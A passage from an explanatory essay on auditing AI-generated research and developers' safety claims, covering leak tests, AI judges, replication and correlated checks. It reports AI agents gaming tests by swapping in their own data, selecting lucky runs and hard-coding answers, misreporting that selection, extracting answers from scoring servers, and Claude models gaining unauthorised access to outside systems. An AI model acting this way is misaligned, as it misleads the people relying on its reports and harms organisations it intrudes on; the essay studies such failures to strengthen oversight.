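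To detect leaks, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80 or 70 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the altered labels. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs and scored 100 per cent in three of them. It had replaced the test data with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself, without looking at the test labels, and it did not always report this in its papers.

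To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and ranked the experiments in each set by their training results. They swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 49 per cent of trials after the swap and never before it. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Both systems were using test scores to decide which work to take forward, much as an agent does when it reports its best seed.

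The other two tests gave more mixed results. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47 per cent of its data sets from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best previous score on each, compared with 18 per cent when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four data sets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The choice of metric also depended partly on the order of the instructions, but neither system seemed to favour whichever metric made its results look better.

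Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the faults. For each fault, the auditor examined 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

| | Paper only | Paper, traces and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Access beyond the paper helped most with leaked data, where correct verdicts rose from 46 to 80 per cent.

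These rates strongly affect deterrence. In the earlier example, a successful overclaim earns 10 and a failed audit carries a penalty of 40. An auditor with only the paper could not deter overclaiming even by examining every submission, because it would penalise honest producers almost as often as dishonest ones. An auditor with the traces and code could deter it by examining 37 per cent of submissions. But a flag from this auditor would still be weak evidence against any particular project. If one project in ten had the fault, only 22 per cent of flagged projects would have it, so a person would need to check each flagged project before anyone imposed a penalty.

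The exact percentages are out of date because both research systems and the auditor are from 2025 or earlier. The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so those faults may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. The advantage of having access to more than the paper should last longer, since even a much better auditor cannot find a discarded run in a paper that does not mention it.

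### A judge that was also a contestant

Lee and colleagues gave their auditor much more material. Ten scientists set out what a follow-up to each of 15 papers would have to achieve, and made 112 corrections to instructions and grading criteria that Claude Opus 5 had drafted. The agents received the conditions in advance, had no time limit, and had to submit their code and logs with the paper.

GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times. A submission had to be honest, complete and good enough to satisfy the scientist. It met each condition only if it passed all the criteria for that condition. To pass a criterion, it needed a favourable verdict in at least three of the four rounds.

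Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed came from only three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four). Only one submission was complete, and none fully satisfied the scientist. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments or training logs for each seed, were missing or inadequate. An auditor cannot count discarded runs without such records, so a producer could benefit from losing records if their absence did not count against the submission.

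Requiring a pass on every criterion is strict. Each submission faced about 18 integrity criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 2 per cent of them, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of faultless submissions would fail. Lee and colleagues also report results with a threshold of 90 per cent of the criteria, which raises the number of submissions that pass on integrity from 21 to 31. All ten additional passes come from the same three agents. Strictness alone therefore explains only a small part of the failure rate.

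A more obvious worry is that GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also received the best score. AI models sometimes give higher scores to text that resembles their own, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored its own papers too generously.

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues had each scientist criticise three anonymous papers, then looked at whether the criteria covered each criticism and whether the judge agreed with it. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had successfully pursued the proposed direction. It agreed with 83 per cent of the major weaknesses that the criteria covered, and with 64 per cent of the covered points about scientific quality and impact.

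This comparison supports using the judge to decide whether a paper did what the scientist had asked. It is weaker evidence about integrity, because the scientists were not asked whether the numbers matched the logs. It also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it is better at revealing faults the judge missed than faults the judge wrongly reported. None of the papers came from GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison cannot rule out favouritism towards that model's papers.

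GPT-6 Astra was chosen as the judge for its consistency. When Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 87 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because a judge that always favoured itself would also be consistent.

Better evidence on favouritism comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude was more lenient, passing seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failing one that GPT-6 Astra had passed, but it also ranked OpenAI's agents first as a group. The number checker, which uses no AI model, certified 76 per cent of the numerical claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8 and 17 per cent for each of the other seven agents. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore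 probably real, at least in numerical accuracy.

The two methods disagreed about Claude Opus 5.5. The judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and these concerned the main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that Claude Opus 5.5 reports its main results more carefully than its other results. An auditor who always checks the same few numbers gives the producer little reason to be careful with the rest, so it makes sense to check some at random.

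### Selected results and unanswered questions

An agent can mislead readers by choosing which numbers to report, even if every number it reports is accurate. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye found that agents overstated their results when writing them up. One of these agents, Claude Fable 5, had achieved only 2 per cent of the human method's gain.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe how such overstatement arose in Owen's InnovationEval. Agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection was removed from the comparison. An auditor with the transcripts could have found the selection without rerunning anything.

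Two newer models did better in the Epoch AI study, but they had already been exposed to the human method. To test whether an agent can invent something, an auditor therefore has to find out what the agent could have learned beforehand from its training data or the internet.

An agent can report its work honestly and still do poor research. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers but satisfied none of the scientists. Kirgis and colleagues tested quality more directly by asking the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers to grade agents' work on the same questions their papers addressed, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but made too little progress to satisfy those researchers.

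Authors who have spent months on a question are well placed to spot a superficial answer, but they may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents would fail.

According to R&D World, the agents' own reviewing tools never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. An auditor who asks for the trace would also get these reviews, and could check whether the agents had fixed each problem, answered the objection or merely added a caveat.

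### Auditing a developer's claims about its own models

AI developers also publish claims about the safety of their own models, which outsiders have to judge while the developers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also includes a review by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

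Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They had the internal version of the report but no other evidence, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not trace its claims to the underlying records. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

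The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have corrected for this, however carefully they checked its argument.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor can therefore accept a developer's main conclusion and disagree about something that the developer's safety policy depends on. The two reviews covered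 different subjects, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's view.

An audit can also improve the evidence before the auditor reads any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some relevant transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

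Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other cases as serious. The original search had failed in the same way as the agent's "41/41" check, because it could not find incidents in records that nobody had included. An outside auditor's request for records gives the producer a reason to check whether its own list is complete.

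### Confidentiality and access

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Transcripts may contain customers' data, and details of how a company trains its models could help competitors. But the same secrecy can hide evidence that the developer finds embarrassing.

METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

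That disclosure helps because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Secrecy does less harm when the evidence is easy to interpret, such as whether a log entry contains 75. A second auditor with the same access would be especially useful when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means.

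Removing evidence sometimes does less harm to an audit. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A right to veto publication is more worrying than a right to remove details. If half of 100 reviews were unfavourable and developers blocked 40 of those, readers would see 60 reviews, of which only ten, or 17 per cent, were unfavourable. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. It also removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But readers cannot tell how many reviews were never published. Auditors could solve this by announcing each audit when it begins, just as a company testing a drug should list every laboratory in advance.

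Developers may also change their claims in response to an audit. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the audit changed. If only the final version appeared, a developer could start with exaggerated claims, correct the ones the auditor caught, and appear to have been careful all along.

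The kind of access an auditor gets matters as much as the amount. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, another version of it, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR could test how the models behaved. But training records were not among these materials, so METR would have had to rely on what OpenAI told it about how the model was trained.

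*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. The lowest involves an audit of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could judge from the level how thorough an audit was, which they can't do from the phrase "independently reviewed".

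The company that commissioned the audit of the four-point gain could similarly ask the auditor to state in the verdict whether they saw only the paper, also saw the code and trace, or checked the trace against outside records and reran the comparison. Confidentiality would be easier to protect here than in a public review, because the auditor could inspect the producer's files on the producer's own computers and send the company only the verdict and the evidence for any fault. But the producer should agree to this access before the agent starts work, because once the results are in, the producer knows which records would damage its claim and can call them confidential.

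## Replication in several environments

An auditor who reruns the four-point comparison on the producer's own model and questions can find out whether the new method helped there. The company that commissioned the audit needs to know whether the method will help with its own model, data and training code, which are different. Testing the method in several environments comes closer to answering that, and can also expose errors that the audit missed. A gain due to leaked questions or a faulty script should disappear when someone changes the questions or the script, while a gain due to a better training method should remain.

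Replication in several environments exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in at least one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results on pictures of handwritten digits, coloured so that a model can often guess the answer from the colour. In two versions of the test the colour usually points to the right answer, and in a third it usually points to the wrong one. Ordinary training methods scored well on the first two versions and badly on the third. A checker who tested only the first two would have reported a successful replication.

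### A ladder of changes

A checker can change one part of the environment at a time, starting with the change that takes the fewest resources. Each change tests a different reason the gain might be spurious.

| What changes | False explanation it can remove | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The reported run was lucky | The agent fitted its method to the test questions |
| Data split (new questions from the same source) | The method suits only those particular questions | Something in the source gives answers away |
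| Dataset (questions from another source) | The gain depends on a quirk of one source | The model saw both sources in earlier training |
| Model family | The gain depends on what one family had already learned | Only small models benefit |
| Scale | The gain exists only in small models | The scoring script favours the new method |
| Code base | A bug or a scoring rule produced the gain | The producer tuned the new method more carefully than the old one |
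| Laboratory | The producer's unrecorded choices produced the gain | Both laboratories rely on the same misleading test |

Seeds matter most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists one small model's scores on the same problems under 16 seeds, and they range from 18.3 to 36.7 per cent, so a producer could report a doubling of accuracy without changing the model.

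A gain that holds across random seeds can still disappear on new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One such method, LIMR, raised a model's average score over ten seeds from 20.7 to 30.7 per cent on AIME'24, but on the 2025 problems the score went from 8.7 to 7.8 per cent. They see this pattern as a sign of overfitting, where a method suits the test it was developed on better than it suits new questions. The 2025 problems are also harder, which may account for part of the difference.

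Both tests could still mislead if the model had an unusual history. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right, raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Other researchers point to the training algorithm or the strength of the starting model, and the question is still open. Testing a second family was nevertheless enough to refute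 the general claim that random rewards improve mathematical ability.

A company about to train a large model based on experiments with small ones needs to know whether the results hold at larger scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting a language model's parameters during training. Several earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives made training twice as fast. But changing a single setting in a baseline that many of those papers used could also double its speed, so much of the claimed gain came from poor tuning of the baseline. When the team tuned every rule equally carefully, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

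A shortcut in the scoring code can survive every change described so far. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined models that did better on multiple-choice tests in other subjects after being trained on mathematics. Before training, a model might end its reply with "The correct answer is B". Afterwards it tended to put the letter in a box, as mathematicians often do with a final result, and some widely used scoring programs count only boxed answers. On one science test, such a program reported a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that also read answers in the text reported a gain of 9.8 points for the same replies.

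Across four pairs of models, 82 per cent of the reported gain came from the format. The share was above 80 per cent on each of the three tests, so a checker who used the same scoring program on all three would have confirmed the false gain each time. Datasets that share a scoring program are therefore not independent tests. When AI readers judged the replies instead, the share was 77 per cent. For a larger pair of models trained in a different way, however, almost none of the gain came from the format.

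Repeating an experiment in another laboratory changes many small things at once, including some that nobody recorded. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and got results that differed by up to 8 per cent, even after averaging over several seeds. They also retested a method called OpenRS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, and found no statistically significant improvement. Another method, DeepScaleR, did improve results across the tests, so the set-up could detect a real gain, which makes the negative result on OpenRS more convincing.

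### The best of many attempts

AI agents can try so many methods that luck alone will produce a high score. Suppose an agent tests 150 methods, none of which changes the model's true accuracy of 71 per cent, and the measured scores are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 76 per cent, or 2.6 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The agent can then report a five-point gain from a run it actually performed, with accurate numbers, even though the method did not improve the model.

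Usually some methods really are better than others. If the methods' true accuracies also vary normally, with a standard deviation of 1 point around 71, the best of 150 will score about 77 per cent on average. Only a fifth of its lead over 71 is real (1²/(1² + 2²)), so its true accuracy is about 72 per cent. Picking the top scorer is still a sensible way to choose a method, but its score is a poor estimate of its true accuracy.

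The best-scoring method, like the best of ten drugs in a laboratory, needs a fresh test with new seeds and new questions. Retesting the top ten methods and reporting the best result would bring back part of the selection bias. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias in their comparison of agents with human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

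Selection also hides how reliable an agent is. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent's best of three runs on one task scored 80.4, while its average was 30.8. The best run may be genuine, but a principal who pays for one more run should expect a score closer to the average.

### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test stops being held out once its results influence what the producer tries next. For example, an agent that knew nothing about the subject could exploit a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions even if the server returned only a total score. It could submit 100 sheets of random answers, each of which would typically score a percentage point or so above or below 50 per cent. It could then reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50 per cent, so that each sheet was slightly better than chance, and answer each question by majority vote. The combined sheet would score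 about 60 per cent, or about 79 per cent with 1,000 submissions, although the agent would still get only half of any new questions right. The method works because each score contains a little information about the answers, which the majority vote combines.

How often this happens in ordinary research is less clear. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that it frequently appears in competitions run by the company Kaggle, when organisers compare scores on the reused test with scores on an unused one. But Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. They also had Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents' scores on the set they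 could consult stayed close to their scores on a set they never saw.

Their explanation is that good methods are usually simple. They condensed each method into a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the original code or the reused test. The fresh agent came within 5 per cent of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 methods. A description that short can hold hardly any answers to particular questions.

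The agents could overfit when the conditions encouraged it. Bertran and colleagues gave them the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10 per cent better than on unseen data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. Using fresh agents is therefore a cheap and fairly accurate first replication, at least for gross overfitting. An entirely false rise from 71 to 75 per cent would have been too small to count as overfitting in this experiment.

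A principal can also make a test last longer by revealing less about the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a procedure for reusing one test many times with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. Bertran and colleagues used a simpler procedure, in which the agent learns only whether its latest attempt beat its previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies up to a seventh improvement, so the method that achieves it must be one of about 14 million, however clever the agent is. With 5,000 test examples, this is few enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the method's score is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. The margin for the agent's first method is 2.4 points. A sharper calculation reduced the margins in the experiments to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The agents did at least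 as well with these limited replies as with full scores.

Hiding the answers from an agent can change how it works as well as how far its score can be trusted. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to write software that recognises Quranic verses in transcripts of recitations. At first the error reports included the expected answers. Codex's programs ended up with 19 to 41 verse numbers written into the code, and their error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's. The team then added a hidden test and told the agents about it, removed the answers from the reports and kept the runs separate. The memorising stopped, and Codex lost its large lead. Its new programs still found and divided the verses more accurately on the hidden recordings, so an agent that memorises answers may also have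 a good method. Because the team made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show which one stopped the memorising.

### Nine agents with one score to raise

The problems of selection and reuse both arose in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an AI safety problem, how to train a model that is more capable than its supervisor. A small "teacher" model stood in for the human supervisor and labelled examples, often wrongly. The agents looked for ways to train a larger "student" model using those labels.

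They measured success by "performance gap recovered", or PGR. As EleutherAI, a research group, explains, this measure also requires a second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, whose accuracy serves as a ceiling. The formula is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's wrong labels.

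The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Both figures come from test data for which the agents had the examples but not the correct answers. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours.

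The agents also found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. Across the project's datasets, these included guessing from how common an answer was, recognising which model had written a piece of code, selecting lucky seeds, extracting answers from the scoring server and running code that the models were supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified these entries.

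Each dataset had a second test, meant to differ from the training data. On the mathematics and coding data, some methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed this test. The second coding test, for example, used harder problems from the same collection. If the pattern comes from how the researchers assembled the data, harder problems will not remove it. Wen and colleagues conclude that others should test such methods on entirely new datasets.

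They tested two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data by applying each to mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to adjust its settings but not its design. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not developed either method against those tests. The second method may have failed on coding because it relied heavily on the student's own judgements before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

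The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the results as having "vanished in production". That describes the score fairly, but it is not a strong reason to reject the method. Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was how they elicited the model's preferences. The method requires a measure of how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to another, but they had asked it only for a one-letter choice, which gave too weak a signal. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing.

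The trial also provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full paper, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data.

### What a failed transfer means

When a gain does not appear in a new environment, the original claim may be false, or it may be true only in environments like the first one. The new test may also have been too weak or badly carried out.

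Suppose a principal considers three explanations for a reported gain equally likely: the method works generally, it works only in environments like the producer's, or the gain was luck. A test in another laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the method works generally, 30 per cent if it works only locally and 5 per cent if the gain was luck. If the test fails, the probability that the method works generally falls from 33 to 11 per cent. But the principal still cannot say with much confidence which of the other two explanations is right, because luck now has a probability of 51 per cent and a local effect 38 per cent.

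Repeating the experiment in the original environment with fresh seeds and questions helps to distinguish a local effect from luck. Suppose the repeat succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the method works there and 5 per cent if the first gain was luck. A success would raise the chance of a local effect to 73 per cent and reduce the chance of luck to 6 per cent. A scoring script that favours the new method would also make the repeat succeed, so the checker still has to find out why the effect is local.

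Wen, Hall and colleagues found that a training rule called Muon beat one called Mars, while another team found the reverse. The initial investigation by Wen, Hall and colleagues suggests that the difference comes largely from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. The other team's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Mars works by averaging out noise, which is more useful when batches are small. If this explanation is right, Muon should overtake Mars as batches grow. Anyone can check that prediction, whereas a producer who says after a failure that a method is "sensitive to context" has not predicted anything that can be checked.

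An effect can differ even between stages of one model's training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages of its training. Both learned from the same responses and rewards, but the later version gained more on average. The claim that a method "works on OLMo-2" may therefore be too broad, and a checker who fails to reproduce a result needs to know exactly which version the producer used.

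Changing one thing at a time is the best way to find the cause of a failure. The Claude Sonnet 4 trial changed the model, its size, the data and the training system together, so its failure could have come from any of them. Changing everything at once is more useful when the test succeeds, because a single success rules out many false explanations. A checker with little money could start with the combined test and test the changes one at a time only if it fails.

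### Fixing the scope and choosing the environments

A producer who has not said where a method should work can dismiss any failure as out of scope, so the claim needs a written scope before the replication starts. For the four-point gain, the producer might claim that the method raises accuracy by at least 2 points on average, on mathematics tests written after the model's training data was collected, for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, when the old and new methods get equal training time and tuning. The producer should also state how far a checker may adjust the settings, how many environments the method has to pass, and how large a loss in any one of them would count as a failure, since an average alone could hide serious harm in one environment. If the producer narrows the claim after a failure, the narrower claim needs a new test.

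The producer should not choose the environments. Lyu scored identical replies with several public scoring programs and compared the gains each program gave for the same pair of models on the same test. The largest and smallest gains differed by a median of 15 points. A producer who could pick the program could therefore report a much larger gain from the same output. Producers could do the same with datasets and model families, and they have usually tried enough of them to know which are favourable.

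Suppose the producer and the principal agree on a list of 20 environments within the claimed scope, and the method works in six of them. A producer who chooses three for the test can pass every time. If the principal draws three at random after the producer has submitted the method, the chance that the method works in all three is less than 2 per cent (6/20 × 5/19 × 4/18).

The random draw also gives the producer a reason to state the scope honestly. Suppose the principal pays 10 for a method that works in all 20 environments on the list and 4 for one that works in six named environments, and pays nothing if the method fails a test. A producer who knows that the method works in only six earns 4 by saying so. If the producer claimed all 20, they would earn less than 0.2 on average under the random draw, but 10 if they could choose the tests. Checkers should not choose the tests either, because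 a checker paid a flat fee will tend to prefer the environment that is cheapest to set up, which is often the producer's own.

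## Combining checks whose errors are correlated

Before relying on the four-point gain, a company could commission an audit, a replication on its own model and a rerun of the code. Each would miss some mistakes, but one may catch what another misses. Combining the checks helps much less when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same mistakes.

### What three checks miss together

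Suppose the audit misses 20 per cent of errors, the replication 30 per cent and the rerun 40 per cent, and the company rejects a claim if any of them finds an error. If the misses are independent, the other two checks are no more likely to miss an error that the audit missed than any other error. All three then miss only 2.4 per cent of errors (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4).

Now suppose one error in ten is invisible to all three, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading test questions, while each check's own miss rate stays the same. The audit still misses 20 per cent of errors, but half of these are the invisible ones. The other half make up a ninth of the visible errors. In the same way, the replication misses two-ninths of the visible errors and the rerun misses three-ninths. Together, the three checks miss

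0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9 × 2/9 × 3/9) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 per cent of errors. If 300 of 1,000 reports contain an error, about 32 faulty reports get through instead of 7, and 30 of the 32 contain an invisible error.

To detect the problem, the company has to run all the checks on the same known errors, such as planted ones, and count the errors that no check catches. Measuring each check separately would not reveal it, because the individual miss rates are the same in both cases. With the blind spot, the replication catches 70 per cent of all errors but only 39 per cent of those that the audit missed. The rerun catches 60 per cent of all errors but only 12 per cent of those that both the audit and the replication missed.

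Another check with the same blind spot would hardly help. If it caught half of all errors, the joint miss rate would fall from 10.7 to 10.3 per cent. A check that caught only a fifth of errors, but caught those in the blind spot as often as the others, would lower the rate to 8.6 per cent.

Extra checks also delay sound work. If each of the three checks independently flags 10 per cent of sound reports by mistake, 27 per cent of sound reports will be flagged at least once. A new check therefore has to find enough errors that the others miss to justify the delay and the work of responding to its flags.

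### Ten tests that count as two

Sometimes the principal averages several scores or takes a vote instead of rejecting a claim after a single objection. Averaging cancels out random errors, but only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose n scores have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between pairs of errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The average is then as accurate as the average of

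n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n independent errors with variance σ². When the errors are correlated, each one also shares some of its variation with the other n − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r.

Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as about 1.8 independent tests. A hundred carry as much as 1.98, and no number of them can reach 2, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated uncertainty to cause trouble when a safety assessment combines many AI-written results.

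*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact variance of raw errors only when the errors are equally variable. The formula can also understate the harm from a shared blind spot. In the example of the audit, replication and rerun, the average correlation between misses is only 0.27, and by the formula the three checks provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Yet all three miss the same error more than four times as often as three independent checks would.

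### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced the problem of correlated errors long before AI systems wrote research papers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same description of a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. If a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

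Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

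About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and ordinary tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the errors that survive one round of checking will be harder for the next round to find, even if nobody is trying to hide them.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million later tests, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language does not correct a misunderstanding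 of the specification, and more than half of the cross-language pairs that the team could compare failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs is 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share. No program written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so using only Codex would have worked better than voting, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

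In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 ordinary programming problems. Voting among five programs again gave only part of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. It raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of that improvement. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 per cent.

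### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

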